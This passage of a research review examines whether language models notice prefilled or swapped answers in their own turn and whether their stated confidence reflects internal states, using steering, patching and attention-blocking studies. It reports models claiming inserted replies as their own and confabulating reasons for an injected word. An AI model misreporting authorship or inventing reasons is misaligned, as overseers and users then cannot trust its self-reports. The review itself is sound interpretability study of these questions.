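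Some models do better when experimenters ask about tampering directly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models everyday preference questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option, either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked whether someone else had written any of the model's earlier text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 said yes in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where the text was, and never said so about text it had written itself. The strongest prompting the researchers tried raised its detection of inserted reasoning to 95 percent. However, warning models in advance about inserted text also produced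 more false alarms.

Models often returned to their own preference without reporting anything wrong. In 28 percent of cases where the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 went against that reply in its final answer but, when asked afterwards, claimed the reply as its own. Whether a model returned to its preference depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed it, while reports of an insertion depended more on the text's style. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models reported the insertion far more often but were hardly more likely to go against the reasoning. A model can return to its preference just because it tends to choose the same answer again, without noticing that anyone has changed its text.

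Whether models reported an insertion also depended on less obvious cues. Some models were more likely to claim a record of programming work as their own if the work had succeeded. In one set of conversations, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the inserted messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them. Models almost never mentioned a replaced turn when they were only asked to continue the conversation.

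The wording of the question also matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models whether they had meant an earlier reply. The models answered yes for 25.3 percent of the replies that a prefill had altered, but they answered quite differently when asked about tampering.

### Recognising one's own writing

A model could spot a replacement if it reliably recognised its own writing, but there is little evidence that models do. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models guess which of the ten had written each of 1,000 texts. They were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. With 500-word texts, 97.7 percent of guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models wrote only 40 percent of the texts.

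Other experiments have found better results, and *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how researchers present the texts. Models did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one, and better when the text appeared in the user's message than when it appeared as the model's own earlier turn. The setup most like a swapped answer was therefore among the harder ones. Models also tended to claim as their own whichever text they considered better. With pairs of texts, how often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61 to 89 percent of the variation in how well it recognised that text. Preference may not be the whole explanation, because most models still scored somewhat above chance against writers of similar general ability.

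Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found a still simpler cue in computer programs, which was length. When five models judged single programs, each model's average accuracy across its own code and others' code was between 49 and 58 percent, where guessing would give 50. When a model had to pick its own program from a pair, its accuracy depended largely on how often its program was the longer one, with a correlation of 0.93. Removing comments and standardising variable names brought ten of twelve retested results down to chance. A classifier trained for the task could still tell most of the authors apart, so the programs contained evidence of authorship that the models did not use.

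Models find reasoning no easier to recognise. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four open models judged whether someone had altered a written chain of reasoning. Even when warned that this might have happened, they scored only modestly above chance, and they did no better on their own reasoning than on another model's. They could often locate an irrelevant step the researchers had inserted, but almost never found where a step had been removed or reworded.

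These results concern paragraphs and programs, whose style can reveal who wrote them. In a test of stated confidence, the swapped answer may be a single word, such as "Sydney", which doesn't show who wrote it. A model can then notice the swap only by finding that the word doesn't fit with what came before.

### The inserted word and the matching thought

Lindsey tested what models check when judging whether they meant to say a word. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Typically, the model called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test while adding the direction for "bread" to the model's activations at the sentence, before the inserted answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident much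 less often, and it made up reasons why bread had come to mind.

Lindsey ran this test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. The first added the direction for a different word, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The second added the right direction only after the inserted answer, while the model was processing the follow-up question, and this did not have a similar effect. The model's verdict therefore depended on its activations from before the answer. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

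**Of all the tests on models, this is the closest to choice blindness.** In the card trick, a person is handed a face they did not choose. Inserting "bread" likewise gives the model a word it did not choose, and the model usually objects. Lindsey then adds a direction that alters the model's internal record to fit the word, and the model objects less often. Doing the same with people would mean changing someone's memory of their choice while leaving the card alone. The transcript is identical with and without the added direction, so rereading it cannot explain the difference. The model's reasons for saying "bread" are certainly confabulated, since Lindsey supplied the word.

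Unlike people, who usually accepted the swapped face, the models usually disowned the inserted word. But a random word is much easier to reject than a second attractive face, so a fairer comparison would insert a word that the model had nearly chosen. The model also never made its own choice, because the inserted word took its place.

The contents of the altered record are also unclear. Lindsey suggests that the model could consult an intention it had formed before answering, or work out again from the sentence what it would have said. Adding "bread" to the activations at the sentence could affect both. If the sentence now seems related to bread, "bread" is a natural response to it, whatever the model had intended. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the added direction had overwritten it, but a model might copy a sentence perfectly and still associate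 it with bread.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, took this further by overwriting stored activations in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They wrote eight pairs of requests, each pairing an open request, such as "Think of a food", with a specific one, such as describing haggis. The model answered and then reported whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. After the model freely chose a food and correctly reported no prefill, the researchers replaced the stored activations at the open request with those from the haggis request. When the replacement was suitably timed, the model falsely reported a prefill for all eight pairs.

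The reverse also worked. When the experimenters inserted "Haggis is" after the open request, the model reported a prefill. They tested five topics where it did so reliably, with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99. When they swapped in the stored activations from the matching specific request, the probability of reporting a prefill fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. They could make this swap after the answer was complete, so it changed neither the answer's words nor the activations at those words.

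Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. Their results do show that its verdict depends on information stored before the answer, at least in this model and on these few topics. But the activations they replaced also represent the request itself. If the stored information is that the user asked about haggis, an answer about pizza would seem out of place even without any memory of an intention, just as it would to an outsider who saw the request and the answer.

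The same study found a subtler form of recognition in five chat models, each of which predicted the next token with less uncertainty when reading its own text than when reading text from any of the others. When the researchers transferred only the part of the change that corresponded to uncertainty and surprise, the model's verdict on whether text had been prefilled stayed the same. Transferring the remaining part reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore respond differently to its own text without using that difference when it reports a prefill, much as people's pupils widened at swaps they did not mention.

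### A secret choice that nobody made

Asking a model whether it meant to say something assumes it had an intention. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) examined a case where no such intention could have existed. He gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, they named one.

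But the text up to "DONE" and the model's state were the same in every run, so one run could not have stored option 8 while another stored option 3. The later answers were spread across all ten options, which means that the choice was made only when the program sampled the tokens of the reply. The models' explanations then fitted whichever option had been sampled.

Both models could recall a secret choice when it was in the text. If the text stated that the choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability when asked later. When Shkolnikov let the program draw an option and left it in the conversation, later answers matched it in about 99 percent of cases. When he supplied a reason along with the choice, the models recovered that reason.

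The model therefore had not made a choice specific to each run before it named one, although it may have had a leaning common to all runs, such as a higher probability for option 7. If a leaning is so strong that nearly every run would name the same food, it is reasonable to say that the model has chosen that food before writing a word. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled fifty answers to each of their open requests and found that the chat version of Llama settled on a single topic far more often than the version without chat training.

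The question "How sure were you when you answered?" has a similar limit. If a model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, those probabilities described its state before the answer was sampled, and a later report of its confidence could depend on them. But sampling added nothing to that state, so if the model says it became certain as it settled on "Canberra", it is describing an event that did not happen.

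## Does stated confidence follow the answer that was swapped in?

A model can fail to notice that its answer "Canberra" has been replaced with "Sydney" and still give a sensible confidence for "Sydney", because it only has to judge the answer in front of it. Researchers have therefore also tested stated confidence directly, by keeping the question the same, changing the answer or its apparent author, and asking the model how confident it is.

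Under the readout account, the expected result depends on which internal state the model reports. If it reports how strongly it favoured the answer now in its turn, its confidence should drop sharply for "Sydney". But it might instead report how settled it was before it answered. The swap doesn't change the activations before the answer, so that number would stay at 90 whichever city the experimenter inserted. **A stated confidence that doesn't change with the swapped answer could still be grounded in a real state**, though not one that concerns that answer.

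| Where the number comes from | A wrong answer replaces the model's own | The same answer moves to the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the model favoured this answer | Large fall | Little change |
| How settled the model was before answering | No change | No change |
| A separate evaluation of the answer | A fall, if the model can tell that the answer is worse | A fall, if the model counts its own choices as evidence |
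| A learned story | Little change while the answer sounds plausible | A change, if training taught the model to stand by its own words |

### Several answers to one question

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, compared confidence in different answers to the same question. They sampled up to 30 answers per question from two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using questions on trivia, academic subjects and logic. After each answer, they recorded the probability the model gave to every possible confidence, such as the digits 0 to 9. They then compared these distributions for each pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

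JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P × log(P / M) over all possible confidences. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The scores clustered near zero, with a long tail of larger ones. Seo and colleagues call this answer-independence and consider it a main cause of overconfidence.

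The divergence ignores how far apart two confidences are. Suppose a model states a confidence of 9 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2 after one answer, and the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55 after another. Its average confidence falls from 8.2 to 6.8, yet the divergence is just under 0.1, which Seo and colleagues count as similar. Two different strings can also express the same answer, or two answers that the model finds equally likely. In either case, the confidences should match.

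Seo and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. They summed attention across layers and found that the stated confidence drew less on the answer than on the question. A second method estimates each token's contribution by gradually changing the input from a blank baseline to the real text. It gave the answer less weight than tokens such as the word "user" and the marker that opens the text. But those tokens are the same in every prompt, so they cannot explain why one answer gets a 9 and another a 6. A token can also have a low weight on average and still strongly affect the stated confidence when the answer is absurd.

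The stated confidence also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which is more telling. On trivia questions, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.56 in the three models that Seo and colleagues tested, where 0.5 is chance, and telling the models to consider their own answer added at most 0.04. Confidence based only on recognising hard questions should do better than that. So should confidence based on how settled the model was before answering, if being settled was related to being right. In these models, the stated confidence seems to have reflected little about either the answer or the question.

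Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then chose a guess, wrote it into the model's turn, and let the model write only the probability. When they put back the model's own answer, 97 percent of the stated probabilities stayed the same, so the prefill alone had little effect.

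On average, the correct answer received only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two received equal confidence in 46 percent of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22 percent. But when Kim and Kang swapped in the answer to an unrelated question, confidence averaged 18 percent. Stated confidence therefore does depend on the answer, at least when the answer has nothing to do with the question.

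The margin is small partly because most of the questions were hard. Each pair required a question that another model had got wrong, and the model under test had answered only 24 percent of these questions correctly. A model that can't tell which answer is right should rate both alike. The margin was 3.6 points on the 9,359 questions the model had got wrong, which implies a margin of about 11 points on the remaining 3,000 or so, most of which it had got right. Even 11 points is a small margin between an answer the model could give itself and another model's wrong answer.

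The wording of an answer affected stated confidence more than whether the answer was correct. The trivia dataset lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the main form received 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative, although both were correct. When Kim and Kang supplied that alternative instead of the main form, the correct answer received slightly less confidence than the other model's wrong one.

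Kim and Kang also found that a model gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. The prompt did not include who had written each answer. They suggest that the model may favour its own answer because it agrees with it, not because it recognises having written it. That seems the simpler explanation, since a model's own answer is by definition one it was inclined to give.

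The same experiment counts against the idea that stated confidence is token confidence put into words. Token confidence was on average 46 points lower for the correct answer than for the model's own answer in the same position. Stated confidence differed by less than a point, both on questions the model had got wrong and on those it had got right in different words. Some of the 46-point difference comes from unfamiliar wording, which greatly lowers token confidence, but stated confidence would still have fallen if it were a readout of token confidence.

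### Confident in what it said?

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found a much larger response to a swapped answer. They asked two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to answer factual questions and then give their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one and asked for the confidence again. They measured the change using logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible output before they are converted to probabilities. Their measure was the average logit for high confidence numbers minus the average for low ones.

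Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement with Qwen to find out what the models were responding to. In their example, the model had said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| The correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
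| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The score before replacement was around 10 in such cases, so all four replacements removed most of the preference for high numbers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is "confident in what it said, not in what is true".

However, they had selected the cases by the same effect they were measuring. They sorted the wrong answers into three groups by how the score changed when they inserted the correct answer, and searched for the internal mechanism only in the group where the score fell sharply. The test with four replacements repeats that search, so it includes only cases where inserting the correct answer lowered the score. The −8.50 therefore doesn't describe wrong answers in general.

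The selection affects the other three rows too. It favours cases where the original answer happened to score unusually high, so almost any replacement would lower the score. It also biases the comparison between "politician" and "priest", because it includes only cases where the true answer scored badly. In one of the excluded groups, the true answer raised confidence through a largely different set of model components.

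Kim and Kang did not select cases this way, and they found that models gave nearly the same confidence to their own wrong answer as to the correct one. They also used larger models and a different prompt, so selection may not explain the whole discrepancy. But selection is reason enough not to treat the large falls in confidence as typical.

Even in the selected cases, the result could occur without the model favoring an answer because it gave it. A model that believes Feilden was an architect should lose confidence when the answer becomes "politician", "priest" or "board game". To separate the effect of believing an answer from the effect of having given it, an experimenter would have to keep the answer the same and attribute it to a different speaker.

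### The same answer from a different speaker

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this with six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or in the user's message with the question. The model then gave its confidence as a percentage, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", or as a true-or-false judgement whose probability the researchers read directly.

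Stated confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn, for all six models and all three methods. The average rise was 15.8 points for the true-or-false judgement, 18.1 for the percentage and 26.8 for the phrases. The rise varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. The pattern also appeared on questions without listed options, on mathematics problems and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where the rise ranged from 7.6 to 22.2 points.

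Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias, but in the main experiment the models had not chosen any of the answers they rated. The researchers put each of the four options into the model's turn, one after another, and asked for a confidence each time. The model would have picked only one of them. Averaged over the models, the confidences for a question's four options added up to between 198 and 315 percent, depending on the method, although only one option could be right. With the answers in the user's turn, they added up to between 135 and 243 percent.

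The rise in confidence is evidence that the model was responding to a cue rather than reporting an earlier state. If it were reporting how sure it had been when choosing, its confidence would depend on that choice. Here the model had made no choice, and the answer was the same string in both conditions. Its confidence changed when the researchers changed the label marking the speaker, along with small details of wording such as "your answer" and "the answer". Eyewitnesses whose remembered certainty rose after confirming feedback are a close human parallel.

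Responding to the label can be reasonable. In Fleming and Daw's model of second-order confidence, people also treat their own choices as evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may assume it would not have given an answer without good grounds. The model could then be faithfully reporting its evaluation, even though the label has misled it. But the experimenter can apply the label to an answer the model had no grounds for giving, so the part of its confidence that depends on the label gives a user no information about the answer.

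None of this rules out some real access alongside the cue. A test for it would keep the label fixed and compare the model's stated confidence in answers it would have chosen with its confidence in answers it would not. Kim and Kang's comparison of a model's own mistakes with another model's comes closest to this. They found a 4.4-point difference, but it may only reflect how plausible each mistake looks to the model.

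To reduce overconfidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's. This cut the average calibration error on MMLU by 10 to 26 points. But three of every four answers the models rated were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have improved calibration, even if the models were no better at judging which answers were right.

### Answers shown, hidden and replaced

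Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues had already varied whether a model could see its own answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed that answer or replaced it with "xx". It also gave advice from an invented second model and asked for a final choice. The study measured token confidence, computed from the probabilities of the two options, so it is only indirect evidence about the confidence a model would state.

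Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 percent of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5 percent when it was hidden. Showing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 points. When the first answer was visible and the second model gave no advice, Gemma never changed its answer.

This extra confidence was unjustified. The researchers compared the model with an ideal observer, which starts from the model's first confidence and updates it correctly. The two agreed almost exactly when the answer was hidden and no advice was given, but the model was 21 points too confident when the answer was visible. The ideal observer should ignore the answer, because the model can recompute its first probabilities from the question and the program's random draw adds no evidence about the city. A person's choice, by contrast, can reveal a signal that the evaluator lacks.

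Here too, the effect depended on attribution. It disappeared when the prompt said that the visible answer came from another language model, with changes of mind in 33.2 percent of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. This rules out the explanation that any answer in the text makes its own repetition more likely.

Kumaran and colleagues tested the replaced answers mentioned earlier on a task the model always gets right, picking the even number from a pair. The model abandoned the inserted wrong answer in 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 8.8 percent for its real one. So a model that tends to stand by what it appears to have said can still reject an obvious error, though it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. These figures average over all the kinds of advice, and they measure changes of mind, not confidence. They later published the work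 in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, where they describe the effect of a visible answer as a way of preserving self-consistency.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared models' confidence estimates with and without their answers present. In one condition, models answered ten questions and estimated how many they had got right. In the other, they only estimated how many they could answer, and answered the questions separately. For GPT-4o on expert-level science questions, the average calibration error was 28 points with the answers present and 16 points without them.

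If models used their answers to judge how well they had done, removing the answers should have made their estimates less accurate. The estimates improved instead, but this does not prove that they were better informed, since lowering estimates for any reason reduces the error on hard questions. Removing the answers increased the error on some easy questions, such as college biology for Llama 3 70B, where it rose from 5 to 17 points.

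### When the user supplies the new answer

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the answer into the conversation. A user can also persuade a model to change its answer, in which case the model writes the new answer itself. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked several measures of confidence through such conversations. The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions. It initially answered about 59 percent of them correctly.

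| The user's second message | Share of answers correct afterwards | Change in stated confidence | Change in answer likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 57.0% | −10 points | +14 points |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives the right one | 84.5% | −15 points | +9 points |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives a wrong one | 44.5% | −17 points | +2 points |

Stated confidence fell by nearly the same amount whether the user had improved the answers or made them worse, while the likelihood of the answer, a form of token confidence, rose in both cases. The rise is unsurprising, because an answer already in the conversation is easy to repeat. Neither measure cleanly reflects how strongly the model holds the answer.

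Tran attributes the fall in stated confidence to the number of turns. But when the user's whole message was "Again, briefly", stated confidence fell by only 1 point, so the wording must matter too. Tran also had not expected a fall, having predicted before the experiment that stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer.

The fall in stated confidence is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. No other model family showed it after all the main kinds of message, and in Microsoft's Phi-4 stated confidence rose. The measures disagree in other models too, though the direction of the disagreement varies.

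Tran also asked Qwen whether each answer was true or false and measured the probability it gave to "true". Before the user's second message, this probability had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. When a user talked Qwen out of a right answer and into a wrong one, the probability of "true" fell by 85 points on average. Qwen therefore had information about the quality of its answer when asked a true-or-false question, but its first stated confidence reflected little of that information.

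### Independent of the answer, yet higher for one's own

The experiments find both that confidence is independent of the answer and that it is higher for the model's own answer. These findings are compatible because the experiments hold different things fixed.

| Experiment | What stayed the same | What changed | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Question and speaker | One sampled answer for another | Usually small |
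| Kim and Kang | Question and speaker | A wrong answer for the correct one | +5.6 points |
| Kim and Kang | Question and speaker | Another model's mistake for the model's own | +4.4 points |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Question and answer | The user's turn for the model's | +16 to +27 points |

Seo and colleagues placed every answer in the model's own turn, so any boost in confidence from ownership was the same for both answers in a pair and cancelled out. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the answer the same, so its content could not affect the comparison. Both results would occur if a model's stated confidence depended only slightly on which plausible answer it was rating and heavily on who appeared to have given it.

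Zhao and colleagues cite *ADVICE* in support of their finding, but the two papers make different claims. In Zhao and colleagues' selected cases, every replacement lowered confidence, so confidence depended heavily on the answer, though not on whether the answer was true. In Kim and Kang's results, confidence fell sharply for answers of the wrong type but barely changed between plausible ones, which suggests how both claims can be partly true.

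These results largely undermine the idea that the tested models' stated confidence reflects how strongly they favoured the answer being rated. The models do seem to evaluate the answer separately, but only coarsely, since they catch a board game offered as an occupation far more reliably than a wrong city. The effects of speaker and wording fit better with the idea that stated confidence is a learned story. How far this applies to today's strongest models is unknown. The experiments that swapped answers and measured stated confidence used open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only the change of speaker was also tested on a model as recent as GPT-5.2.

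Even the small models' stated confidence might partly reflect how settled they were before answering. In Kim and Kang's experiments, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70 for the models' own answers, so it carried some information about which were right. It carried much less about which of two answers to the same question was right. The information could have come from how settled the models were beforehand, or from recognising hard questions, which an outside observer could also do. Replacing the answer changes neither the question nor the model's earlier state, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

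## Does changing the internal state change the stated confidence?

When an experimenter replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney" in an answer, a model may lower its confidence just because "Sydney" looks wrong, as it would to any reader. The experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the question, the answer and the request for a confidence the same, and changing only the activations the model computes from them. If the stated confidence then changes, it must depend on the altered activations.

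Kumaran and colleagues ran the fullest series of such experiments, mostly on Gemma 3 27B, to learn when a model works out its confidence. Under the **just-in-time** hypothesis, the model does so only when asked, by going back over the question and answer. Under the **cached retrieval** hypothesis, it evaluates the answer automatically, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it when asked. Either process could produce a sensible estimate, but only under the second hypothesis does the model already have a confidence to report when it is asked.

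In the main experiment, Gemma first answered trivia questions, getting 77 percent right. A second prompt then showed it each question with its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning. The two most important tokens in this prompt are the line break just after the answer, called the post-answer position, and the colon at the end, called the reporting token, after which Gemma names a class. The confidence request comes after the post-answer position, so any evaluation stored there was made before Gemma processed the request. The main control was the token immediately after the post-answer position.

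### Pushing confidence up and down

To get a steering direction, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added this direction to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, on 200 other questions, where Gemma's confidence averaged 0.55.

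Steering at the post-answer position markedly raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. At the reporting token, the effects peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. This order fits the idea that Gemma evaluates the answer and then moves the result to the reporting token. Steering had no effect at the control token or at an earlier colon within the instructions.

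Artificial changes can also disrupt a model in a general way. Kumaran and colleagues report that all their interventions kept the activations within their natural range, but their figures don't quite support this. At the stronger of the two main settings, the steered activations had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 with the originals (1 means the same direction), while the natural range between questions started at 0.998. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because the weaker setting stayed inside the range and steering disturbed the control token just as much without changing the confidence.

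Another concern is that the direction, which was derived from stated confidence, might change the model's choice of words without changing any evaluation, a problem known as causal bypassing. The concern is greatest at the reporting token, whose last activations directly determine the output. It also applies to Miao and Ungar (2026). *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports that steering shifts stated confidence roughly in proportion to the steering strength across several models and datasets.

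Two other studies make it less likely that steering changes only the model's wording. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) computed a direction for Qwen3-8B without using any confidence reports. They gave the model conversations in which a user rewarded paragraphs that met a hidden rule, such as containing a dash, and subtracted the activations just before the text met the rule from those just after. Steering along this direction made the model say "yes" more often when asked whether a partly finished solution to a mathematics problem would turn out correct, and less often when asked whether it would turn out incorrect. The steering was therefore not simply making the word "yes" more likely. Because they steered every token, the result does not show where the model keeps information about whether the solution will be correct.

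In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) interrupted three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models whenever one proposed an answer and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the high and low ratings to derive a direction in the model's activations. Ratings were 4.3 to 6.1 points higher when they added this direction than when they subtracted it, and the probability that the next word would be "Wait" or another sign of reconsidering was 0.59 to 0.74 lower. So the direction affects what the models do next as well as the number they give. A second direction, which separated final answers from earlier proposals, changed the probability of reconsidering about as much but moved the rating by only 0.6 to 1.2 points.

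### Removing information and putting it back

Steering shows that activations at the post-answer position can influence the confidence rating. Patching tests whether those activations contain enough information to determine it. For 200 questions on which Gemma had reported high confidence, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input for each answer token with an average over 100 other answers. This removed the information identifying the answer, and Gemma's reported confidence fell to the lowest class. The researchers then restored the original activations at one position and one layer, leaving the answer corrupted.

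Restoring the post-answer position at layer 25 recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence. If confidence had fallen from 85 to 5 percent, this would have brought it back to about 24 percent. Restoring the control token recovered nothing (−1.4 percent). Restoring the reporting token after layer 30 recovered nearly everything, inevitably, because the output comes directly from that token.

The opposite test leaves the answer intact and replaces the activations at a single position with an average. Kumaran and colleagues used the mean over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers, which removes whatever is specific to the current answer. This replacement disrupted the ratings at the post-answer position, most strongly at layer 25, and at the reporting token after layer 30. It had no effect at the control token. The disruption was only partial, so the information must also have been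 present at other positions or layers in Gemma.

A follow-up gives a clearer view of these other copies. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its answers and asked whether each was correct, yes or no. When they corrupted the answer, restoring the post-answer position recovered about 74 percent of Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But averaging out that position alone had no effect at any layer. Averaging out the answer's last token did severe damage, and averaging out both did even more at some middle layers. So the post-answer position holds a usable copy of the evaluation, but Gemma can do without it. The last answer token is harder to interpret, because changing it also damages the answer Gemma is supposed to evaluate.

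### Trading activations between questions

The post-answer position might also hold information about the answer itself, which Gemma later uses to work out a confidence. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues ran activation swaps on 400 high-confidence questions. They replaced each question's activations at the post-answer position with those from another question (the donor), once using a high-confidence donor and once using a low-confidence one. They did the same for low-confidence questions, reusing some because they had only 221. Donors matched recipients in question and answer length.

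Activations from an unrelated question might change the rating regardless of what they contain, so swaps between questions of similar confidence serve as a baseline. Relative to that baseline, low-confidence donors lowered the rating and high-confidence donors raised it, most strongly at layer 26. Swaps at the control token produced no such shift. Since the donor's answer was unrelated to the recipient's question, the donor must have supplied something more general than information about a particular answer.

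That something need not be an evaluation of the answer. If a model worked like the question-only reporter and stored its 90 or 40 at the post-answer position, the donor's number would come with the swap. **An activation swap shows that the stored signal drives the report, but not that the signal concerns the particular answer.**

The follow-up by Kumaran and colleagues provides the missing evidence. For each of 1,929 questions, GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer, a clearly wrong one and an unrelated one. Gemma's average confidence was 0.31 in the plausible answers, 0.12 in the clearly wrong ones and 0.06 in the unrelated ones. A model that based its confidence only on the question would have given all three the same rating. Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on the post-answer activations for Gemma's own answers, then applied it to GPT-4o's clearly wrong answers. The probe's AUROC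 for predicting which of these Gemma would accept was 0.84.

Gemma's signal therefore depends on the answer. It is an evaluation of a question and an answer rather than a trace of having produced the answer, since it also appears after answers that Gemma never gave.

### Cutting the connections

Information moves between tokens only through attention, so an experimenter can trace its route by blocking one token's attention to another. Kumaran and colleagues did this with the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the answer and the reporting token. They also used a much shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9, and there they blocked attention in twelve consecutive layers at a time. The table gives the approximate share of ratings that changed.

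| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Reporting token to control token | 10% |
| Short | Reporting token to question and answer | 10% |
| Short | Reporting token to post-answer position | 21% |
| Short | Post-answer position to answer | 20% |
| Long | Reporting token to question and answer | 10% |
| Long | Reporting token to post-answer position | No more than the control |
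| Long | All later tokens to post-answer position | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens to answer | 70% |
| Long | All later tokens except the post-answer position to answer | 40% |

In the short prompt, information moves from the answer to the post-answer position at layers 22 to 28, and from there to the reporting token at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the reporting token's direct attention to the question and answer changes no more ratings than the control does. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this rules out just-in-time computation.

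The conclusion is too strong because the evidence covers only the reporting token. Gemma could also evaluate the answer while reading the request for a confidence rating, at any of the tokens before the reporting token, and then pass the result on. The last row of the table suggests that this may happen. When only the post-answer position could read the answer, 40 percent of the ratings still changed, so much of the information normally takes other routes, some of which may run through the request. The blocking method can also miss information that moved between tokens at earlier layers, which is why Kumaran and colleagues advise caution about null results.

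One of their positive results also disappeared with the long prompt, where blocking the reporting token from attending to the post-answer position had no effect. Their explanation is that the information can travel through the many tokens in between. This is plausible, since blocking every later token from attending to that position did change 20 percent of ratings. But that leaves only the short prompt as evidence for a direct path, and even there about four fifths of the ratings stayed the same.

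### Is it token confidence in disguise?

Answer swaps did not rule out that stated confidence reflects how settled a model was before it answered. A natural place to look is the colon just before the answer, because the final activations there determine the probabilities for the answer's first token. Kumaran and colleagues steered, restored and averaged out the activations at the colon. None of these interventions changed the stated confidence more than the same intervention did at the control token.

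This counts against the idea that Gemma reports how settled it was. The steering result is the most informative of the three null results. Averaging out a position can have no effect if the model has another copy of the information, as happened with the post-answer position in the follow-up. For answers longer than one token, the colon position gives only the first token's probabilities, since those of later tokens come from activations within the answer.

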